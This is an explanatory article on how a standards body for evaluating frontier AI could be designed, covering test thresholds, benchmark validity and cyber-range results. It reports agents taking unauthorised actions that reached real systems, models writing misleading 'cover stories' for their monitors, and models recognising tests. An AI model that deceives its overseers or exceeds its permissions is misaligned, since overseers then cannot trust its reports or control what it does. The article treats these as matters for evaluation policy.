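# How to design a standards body that evaluates AI systems

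## What would an AI evaluation standards body do, and why has one been proposed?

An AI evaluation standards body would set the rules and tests that governments, buyers and the public can use to judge AI models and the companies that train them. It would focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, because these are the most likely to help someone break into a company's network or make a dangerous pathogen.

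On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called on the United States to set up an AI evaluation standards body. He modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

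IQT, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, made an earlier proposal for an AI "evaluation authority" after eight people had spent several months auditing a single language model, RoBERTa. IQT argued that an authority would lower the cost of evaluation. People have to work out what might go wrong with a type of system and write tests for it, but a computer can then run those tests on the next system for almost nothing. IQT pointed to Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested the safety of electrical goods since 1894, as a precedent. The argument holds well for a narrow task such as picking out names in a text, which is what IQT had audited. It holds less well for frontier models, because existing tests become inadequate as the models advance, and people have to identify possible problems and write tests again.

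### Four jobs

An AI evaluation standards body might write standards, run tests, audit companies, or approve the auditors. People debating the proposals often conflate these jobs, which are easier to tell apart in an industry that separated them long ago.

In European crash tests of new cars, for example, the standard is a set of international regulations that fix the car's speed, the kind of barrier and the maximum force allowed on the dummy's chest. Engineers at a test laboratory then run the car into the barrier at the required speed and read the sensors. Inspectors audit the factory repeatedly over the years to check that the cars coming off the line match the one that was tested. A national authority decides which laboratories are competent to run the tests, and can withdraw its approval.

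Any one of these jobs can fail even if the others are done well. A laboratory may perfectly carry out a test that is too weak. After a car passes a strict crash test, the factory may switch to cheaper steel, and nobody at the laboratory would notice.

The AI counterpart of a crash test is an evaluation, which is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare two models by their scores. Other evaluations are more like exercises, in which the evaluator might give the model some tools and a simulated company network and record how far it gets. Anyone writing a standard for such a test has to fix the whole procedure in advance, including the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring. They should also decide which result should stop a release.

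An audit covers more than a model's score. An auditor who is independent of the developer checks the company's claims, systems and practices against a standard. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, sets out questions the agency thought an auditor should ask. Some concern the system, including whether it is fit for the use people will make of it and whether the company has reduced the risks enough. Others concern the company, including whether the training data is of good quality and known origin, whether anyone monitors the system after release, and whether someone who had no part in building it has the power to object, which a benchmark can't show.

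The fourth job, approving auditors, is called accreditation. A higher body formally recognizes that an auditor or test laboratory is competent and independent. Without accreditation, anyone can claim to be an AI auditor, and a developer can choose a lenient one. Accreditation is harder where no agreed standard exists. One commenter told NTIA that if AI auditors could be held liable for false assurance, as financial auditors can, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. AI audits often have to weigh many factors, however, and NTIA argued that auditors must then disclose their scope and method, because otherwise nobody can compare one audit with another.

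### How frontier models are tested now

Developers are the first to test their AI systems. They have access to the training records and unreleased versions, and NTIA found in 2024 that in-house evaluation was more mature than independent evaluation. Developers commonly publish some of the results in a model card, a document that describes a model and how it performed.

The American government's institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier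 AI National Security Testing* announced the new agreements, which provide for evaluations before release and joint research. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Its staff may also test versions with reduced safeguards, according to a summary of the announcement in Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. This is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out for someone who gets around the refusal.

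Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, access to leading models before launch, and priority use of public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. It evaluated over 30 models between November 2023 and December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It also gives away much of its testing software so other researchers can run the same kind of test.

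Private groups also evaluate AI systems. The best known is METR, a non-profit research organisation that measures, among other things, how long a task an AI agent can finish on its own. METR has no legal power to demand access to a model.

For the most part, the institutes don't either. Britain's AI Security Institute describes its work with two of the largest developers as voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In August 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended that system but declined to rule out a law, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In 122 test runs in late July, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Some of the agents reached real systems outside the test, though the institute found no resulting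 harm. The episode shows that whoever tests frontier models needs secure facilities as well as good tests.

### What critics object to

The weak point of outside evaluation is that it depends on the AI company's consent. According to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the company decides whether an outside evaluator gets access, for which release and on what terms, and the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement. Evaluators can then examine only what the company chooses to show them. They also have some reason to avoid offending the company, because they need its permission for the next evaluation.

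The engineering association IEEE told NTIA that relying on a developer's own tests is "a clear conflict of interest". The agency agreed that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, but added that companies might look less hard for problems if they had to publish their internal findings. This is more an argument for adding outside testing than for requiring companies to publish everything.

Another complaint concerns the science of evaluation. Benchmarks become less useful over time, evaluators often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a certificate is of little use for a system that its developer keeps changing. The Council on Foreign Relations piece lists all of these problems and concludes that no settled science of frontier assessment exists. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly calls model evaluation a new and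 rapidly evolving science. A new organisation would face the same difficulty, and a better charter would not remove it.

Hassabis was responding to a different problem. In the summer of 2026, nobody in the United States knew the rules. In June the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the Anthropic episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in the interview reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

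The government's own testers could not supply the missing procedure. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported a belief that the centre had lost influence in fights between agencies over AI policy. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework that asks companies for previews of powerful models before release, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell what a model had to do to satisfy the government, or whether the tests were any good. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, argues more generally that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes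 outputs entirely on institutional faith when it could ask for evidence that others can verify.

### The Hassabis proposal

In his essay, Hassabis proposes a testing regime that can change as fast as the models do. He argues that this is needed because companies and countries are racing each other, the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and experts disagree about what comes next. He told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber capabilities, and graver biological and nuclear ones.

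The body would first decide which models to test by choosing benchmarks and setting thresholds on them, and it would update both as models improve. A model that met the thresholds would be called "Frontier-class" and its maker a "Frontier Lab", regardless of where the model was made or whether others could download it. Models below the thresholds, for example from a start-up or university, would be exempt. Hassabis expects companies to want the label because being tested would show that they matter.

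Frontier Labs would then share their models, voluntarily at first, for review "up to 30 days before release". This sets a maximum period but no minimum, so a lab that shared a model four days before release would still comply. Kahn gives the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule than the one in the essay.

During the review, evaluators would measure what the model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would take part where national security is at stake. Evaluators could also test agents, which are models that act over many steps with little supervision, for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. Hassabis also wants evaluators to confirm that the developer watermarks AI-generated images and that the model sets out its reasoning in words a person can read.

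Hassabis suggests renewing the tests perhaps every quarter at first, and dropping any benchmark that is outdated or saturated, meaning that the best models all score too high for it to distinguish between them. The body would consult the labs on the early versions. In time it would build its own held-out tests, whose questions it would keep from the labs, to prevent overfitting. If a model has in effect practised on the test questions, its high score is a poor guide to how it will do on anything else.

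Besides the tests, Hassabis proposes that the body encourage companies to publish model cards, maintain strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and adequately fund safety research. The body could also work with the government to promote an "ecosystem" of third-party auditors, who would help with assessments and new benchmarks. After releasing a model, labs would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.

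The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should be in the majority, including winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), alongside people from industry and government. Industry would provide most of the funding. The body would need a lot of money to compete for scarce engineers and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing uses.

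Hassabis intended the voluntary phase to be temporary. Once the assessment protocol had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before its developer could deploy it in the US market. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs, which testing organisations do not usually do. He hoped other countries would use the American scheme as a starting point for shared standards. He wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of 2026.

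### What the essay leaves undecided

Hassabis says a lot about writing standards and running tests, but little about the other two jobs. The "auditors" in his essay are mostly extra testers. He assigns nobody to check whether a Frontier Lab really vets its staff, or to decide which auditors are fit to work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the safety non-profit LawZero, asked for one of the missing pieces, a process of independent audits to establish whether companies had met the body's standards. Kahn reports that Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary participation but wanted a precise roadmap for making it mandatory.

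The essay contains no such roadmap. Its only condition is "effective and robust," and Hassabis does not say who would judge whether it has been met. If the labs decide, or a board on which they have strong influence, the voluntary phase could last as long as suits them. He also does not define "pass." After an evaluator finds that a model can help with a cyberattack, someone must still decide how much help is too much and whether good safeguards make up for it.

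A Council on Foreign Relations article raises further problems with the proposal. A body funded by fees from the companies it tests would resemble the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The article also describes a security risk that has no parallel in stockbroking. A body with early access to every frontier lab's models would be among the world's most attractive targets for spies, and some of its findings would themselves be national security secrets. The article also questions whether allies in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would readily accept an American, industry-funded arbiter. It proposes splitting the work from the start, so that only neutral money pays for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while industry money pays for shared testing equipment. Hassabis's single body would do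 both from one budget.

A rule about access to the US market would bind any foreign company that wants American customers. As Kahn points out, it would not apply to a government that builds a model for its own army, though such a model could still put people everywhere at risk.

### Who welcomed it and who did not

Rivals praised the plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk thought it a good starting point for discussion, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, who generally opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. But the agreement was limited. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the plan with two others. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, similar to the aviation regulator, that could block a release from the first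 day, and Altman wanted an American-led international forum closer to the nuclear inspectorate. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said that "self-regulation is not viable", and the analyst Carmi Levy called the proposal self-serving. Smaller companies feared they would be at a disadvantage because certification would require lawyers and security teams that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ and start-ups lack. In September the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

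By then the federal version had stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The three labs turned to a body of their own, without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Federal policymakers are still pursuing the issue. Six companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in Congress.

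The labs' plan divides the work differently from Hassabis's essay. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Li Jia's (李佳) Chinese account of The Information's story, lists the intended tasks: support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting safety incidents, guidance on how labs should carry out their existing promises, and a system for certifying auditors. Hassabis left out the last of these. The working group had not decided whether the new authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of that work, but some members of the group doubted that it has the resources to keep up.

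## Which models and which risks should be tested, and when?

A standards body couldn't test every AI model in depth, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to test. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some also use the developer's revenue or spending. Hassabis would use benchmark scores instead. Each rule covers different models, and a developer that wanted to avoid testing could get around each one in a different way.

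### Training compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that President Biden's executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, while the European Union's AI Act set one of 10²⁵. The lower threshold would give a standards body many more models to test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The three do not include Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose ability to find software vulnerabilities had alarmed the White House a month earlier. Either Mythos took less compute than those older models or, more likely, outsiders did not know how much it took. A body that used a compute threshold would have to make developers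 report how much compute they used.

Compute is an attractive basis for choosing which models to test because a developer knows the figure before training starts and can notify the body months ahead. A compute-based rule also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can manage a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year.

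But risk does not jump at 10²⁶. A developer can escape the rule by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵, which uses 1% less compute and sacrifices hardly any ability. Training compute has also become a worse guide to ability. Early rules focused on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that two other factors have since grown in importance. One is reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns by trial and error, and the other is the computing power used to run the finished model.

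*Beyond Training* (2026), citing Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways a developer can reach frontier ability while staying below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model it already has, or using an unusually large amount of compute to run a model. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. None of the legal thresholds that *Beyond Training* compares imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model.

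*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions that a compute threshold must meet to work, even when training compute is counted honestly. Training a dangerous model must require a large cluster of chips that somebody monitors, and models below the threshold must be harmless. The first condition fails if developers learn to spread one training run over many small data centres, because a run far above the threshold could then go unnoticed. More efficient training would undermine the second, because developers could train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold.

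### The developer's size

California's 2025 law SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP whose developer had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. The revenue condition spares small companies and universities the paperwork. It also exempts a fast-growing company that releases a dangerous model before its annual revenue reaches $500 million. A company might also avoid the law by putting a model in a subsidiary with no sales, unless the law counted the whole group's revenue.

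Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, combined with either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no customers yet.

A threshold based on training cost would not catch a cheap but capable model from a small developer. Legislators had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost $6 million. An early version of New York's RAISE Act tried to cover such models with a special rule for distilled models (smaller models trained on the output of larger ones) that cost at least $5 million. The final text does not include this rule, which CSIS observes would have missed any small, powerful model made by another technique. California governor Gavin Newsom had raised the same worry in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047,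 whose main threshold was $100 million of compute, writing that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous."

### Benchmark scores

The body cares about what a model can do, and a score measures that more directly than a budget does. Under Hassabis's rule, a small or inexpensive model would count as frontier if it performed like a frontier model. Anthropic also accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

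If a benchmark score decides which models need testing, somebody has to run the benchmark first. A developer that runs it can keep the score down by allowing the model one attempt instead of ten, or by withholding tools. Nobody can apply the rule before the model exists. A general benchmark can also miss a specialized model, such as one that knows a great deal about viruses and little about anything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests setting one threshold for general ability and others for particular fields of risk, and testing any model that meets at least one of them.

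Hassabis's version has a further problem. If the thresholds rise as models improve, "Frontier-class" will always mean close to the best. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a better model comes out. If the threshold rose above that model's level, the next developer to build one equally capable would be exempt. The body would need a fixed threshold for danger in each field as well as a moving one for the frontier.

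The three rules work better in sequence than as alternatives. Compute or spending can serve as a simple first filter. Developers whose models meet the threshold would have to notify the body and put the model through a short set of screening tests under its supervision. A high score in any one dangerous field would then lead to full testing. The body should also be able to add a model by name if the earlier steps missed it. The European AI Office can already do this for models below 10²⁵ FLOP. California considered a weaker power, under which the attorney general would have reported the problem to the legislature and waited for a new law, but later dropped the proposal.

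### Which risks

Anthropic's framework lists four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up the other three. The state bills that CSIS compared all cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most now include loss of control.

Of these risks, cyberattack is the easiest to test for, since an evaluator can build a practice network, let the model attack it and see whether it gets in. Biological risk is harder to test for because evaluators can't let a model make a real pathogen. They have to use substitutes, such as questions written by virologists or trials that compare novices who have the model's help with novices who don't.

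Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's wishes in ways the developer cannot stop, for example by copying itself or switching off the software that monitors it. The model's own behaviour can make tests for this risk unreliable. Hassabis's plan relies partly on readable reasoning, but *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the companies' most advanced internal models, that some of these models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for their human monitors. Written reasoning that shows no sign of deception is therefore weak evidence that a model is not deceiving anyone, and evaluators also need to check what the model did.

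Everyday harms are less dramatic but much more common. A model may favour some job applicants because of their race, or invent a court case that a lawyer then cites. The European Union's Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, partly covers such harms by including risks to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. American bills define "catastrophic" incidents as those on the scale of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage, which a biased hiring tool would be unlikely to reach.

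In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues for a narrow remit. He wants the government to be able to block a model, but because that is so much power, he would limit it to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. An official who could block a model for being "biased" might use the power against a company whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers about politics. Amodei also says that Anthropic did not support binding rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and a law written too early could have created pointless work while missing the real risks. A new body with few engineers has the same reason to start with a short list of risks.

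By contrast, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A company whose model had passed tests for bioweapons and hacking could advertise it as officially tested, and a hospital or employer might take that to mean the model was fair and reliable.

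CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. The example supports a wider scope, but it also suggests that bias should be tested in the finished product. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on the employer's instructions, the applicants and what a manager does with the ranking, and an evaluator who has only the underlying model can see none of these. The standards body should make only the tests for catastrophic risks a condition of release. It should also measure bias and reliability and publish the results, though audits of finished products would remain necessary. Every certificate should list the risks that nobody tested.

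### Whether a test measures what its name says

Choosing a risk to test is of little use if the test measures something else. Construct validity is how far a score supports a claim about what the test is supposed to measure. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park would have poor construct validity for driving in traffic, however carefully the examiner marked it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the validity of published benchmarks for language models. A keyword search and screening by a language model narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522, and 29 experts chose 445 of these to review in detail. Of the 445, 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave any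 evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The last figure is worrying for any body that plans to set a threshold, because if a model must score 70 to count as dangerous and scores 69, the body has to know whether a second run might give 72. The percentages are approximate, since reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that developers had released without peer review, and many of the tests for dangerous abilities come from developers. It therefore shows that academic benchmarks are often weak, but not whether developers' tests are any better.

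*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested the validity of benchmarks by comparing how they rank models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks with unusable results. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning mostly agreed with each other, but the correlation between rankings from safety benchmarks that shared a label was often near zero or negative. The tests aren't necessarily bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several different things. But a standard that requires models to pass a bias test has to name the test.

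A benchmark's name can mislead people about what it measures. BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, typically asks questions like who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than it followed other bias benchmarks. Developers often report no other bias test when they release a model, so a company could improve its model's reasoning and appear to have made it fairer. A standards body could run the same comparison on each new test before adopting it. The study took about 1,050 hours on one high-end chip, which is very little computing for an organisation that tests frontier models.

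*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether popular benchmarks address the dangers named in the European Code of Practice, which lists 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies that developers should assess. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which items on the list each question tested. They had first compared the model's labels with experts' labels on 597 questions and found good agreement.

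On average, 62% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and 31% for unreliable performance, though a question could count towards both. Across the whole collection, 31 questions dealt with offensive hacking, 17 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 with autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or carry out AI research.

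When Prandi and colleagues grouped the questions by the Code's four main risks, they found that 88.2% related to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to weapons of mass destruction, 0.8% to cyberattack and 0.4% to loss of control. The first figure overstates how well the benchmarks cover manipulation, because it includes every question about hallucination or bias. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on which any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. Only 642 questions, a third of one per cent, directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception.

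The low figures also need careful interpretation, because the researchers chose only six benchmarks, none designed to test for weapons or hacking. They left out a SecureBio biology test that their own survey found both OpenAI and Anthropic used, and they acknowledge that developers also commission confidential evaluations from groups such as METR. The study therefore doesn't rule out that someone was testing for these dangers in 2025, but it does show that a developer could report excellent results on nearly 200,000 questions and reveal almost nothing about whether its model could help with a cyberattack. A standards body will have to build or commission most of its catastrophic-risk tests.

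### When to test

Hassabis's plan and the White House framework both call for testing before release, but a model can be dangerous before customers get access. In November 2026 Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If only models headed for release had to be tested, the body would never see the ones kept internal, and companies would have another reason not to release a model.

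The sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Unreleased models also caused serious incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from some risks. A terrorist cannot ask it for help, for example, and some insiders see internal-only use as a solution for reasons like this. It does much less to prevent loss of control, since the company's own staff may give the model access to their code and computers and let it work unsupervised for hours. Thieves can also steal the model, and if it is good at AI research, it may help build its successor before any outsider has examined it. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI was less direct, telling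 Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, which does not address any of these risks.

Anthropic's framework partly addresses internal use. It would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internally deployed model that is "substantially riskier" than the public ones. An independent evaluator would review the report and have access to the developer's most capable models. But the developer would decide which models were substantially riskier, and it could train a model, use it heavily and replace it between reports. Anthropic acknowledges that reports may need to become more frequent.

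The body can decide when to test a model by what the developer lets it do. An experimental version that a few researchers study in isolation could go untested, since developers make many of these and could fairly object that an outside test of each would halt research, including research on safety. Evaluators would test a model for loss of control, hacking and AI research ability before the developer gave it to staff generally, or allowed it to change code or run experiments on its own. They would test for misuse by outsiders before release, and test again whenever the developer added powerful tools, weakened the safeguards or retrained the model. The compute filter also helps, because a notice at the start of training gives evaluators time to prepare.

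### A worked example

Suppose a start-up has used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model called Heron. The company has $90 million in revenue and spends $400 million a year on research. Heron's general scores are a little below the frontier, but it matches the best models in biology. Staff have used it to write code for four months, and the company wants to release it in 30 days.

Heron exceeds the European compute threshold but not California's, and the company is too small to be covered by California's law or Anthropic's proposal. The standards body Hassabis proposes would also exempt Heron, unless the body set a separate threshold for biology.

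If the body does test Heron, it can set out the evidence as in the table below. The novice trial in biology should come first, because release would give strangers access to the ability it tests. The logs of internal use are almost as urgent and are easy to obtain. The gap in the evidence on discrimination need not delay release, as long as the body publishes it and employers know that nobody has tested Heron for hiring.

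| Domain | Kind of test | Evidence available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Heron attacks a simulated company network with standard hacking tools | Developer's own test: 2 successes in 10 attempts, with safeguards on | No test with safeguards off, and no independent run |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Expert-written questions, then a trial of novices with and without Heron's help | Very high score on the biology questions | No novice trial and no chemistry questions |
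| Loss of control and deception | Tasks that give Heron a chance to disable monitoring or hide a mistake, plus a review of logs from internal use | No violations in 200 simulated tasks | Heron may have recognised the tests, and no outsider has read four months of logs |
| Automated AI research | Research tasks with a time limit, compared with human engineers | None | No measure of how far Heron could speed up work on its successor |
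| Discrimination | Pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name | High accuracy on BBQ | The score may reflect reasoning, and no hiring product exists to audit |
| Unreliability | The same questions repeated and reworded, with a check of every source Heron cites | One attempt at a general-knowledge benchmark | No evidence on consistency or invented sources |

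## How can the tests keep up with the models?

Tests of hacking ability can now saturate within months, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum. A standards body would need dynamic evaluation, in which evaluators renew the tasks on a schedule. It would also need a way to compare a model that took this year's test with one that took last year's.

### How quickly hacking tests wear out

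Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then set capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden string of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

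These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

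The conditions favoured the attacker because the model started with access to the network, the network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one. It also warned that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the best models.

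By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, though with so few attempts the rise could be luck. It was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute's collection of shorter tasks was also becoming too easy to measure the limits of the best models. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even though each would take an expert at least eight hours and AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without that cap, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task had to be before models began to fail.

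AISI's next range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. The model started on a machine with network access but no login, and had to recover a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password for the research domain.

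OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did it in all 12 runs when AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November. GPT-6 Astra did it in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

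The two successful models differed only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The success rate on the range jumped from 0% to 100% between one model and its successor, so it gave no warning that models were about to solve the range.

The test conditions limit what the result means. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the caveats in AISI's technical report. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No human or AI defender responded to the attack, and the systems lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly inside the simulation. Unlike most companies' networks, the test network had no cloud services or real users.

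AISI also disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network once they can reach its internal systems, but weaker evidence that they can reach those systems unaided. If AISI fixes the router, the range will become harder, and a later model that fails on it won't necessarily be less able than Astra.

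A range that the best model has beaten can still be used to test weaker models. It can show when a dangerous ability reaches models that anyone can download, which no developer can withdraw. In July AISI found on The Last Ones that GLM-5.2, one such model, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that those two models performed about equally on three newer ranges, though neither completed the institute's hardest range.

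### Ways to renew a test

The simplest method is to replace some of the questions on a schedule. Experts write new ones, evaluators try them on existing models and discard any that are ambiguous, and the best replace the oldest or easiest questions. LiveBench, a public benchmark that covers mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills, works this way. Its maintainers replace questions in regular releases, and in 2025 they added tasks in which the model works as a coding agent. The main drawback is that experts have to keep writing questions. If a body has 600 questions, replaces a sixth of them every quarter and discards half of all drafts, its experts have to write 200 a quarter.

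Each new edition of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, replaces the whole test at once. The second edition came out in 2025 and the third, made up of small games without instructions, in 2026. A new edition gives models plenty of room to improve, but its scores can't be compared with earlier ones, and models can soon approach the maximum score. In September OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the third edition.

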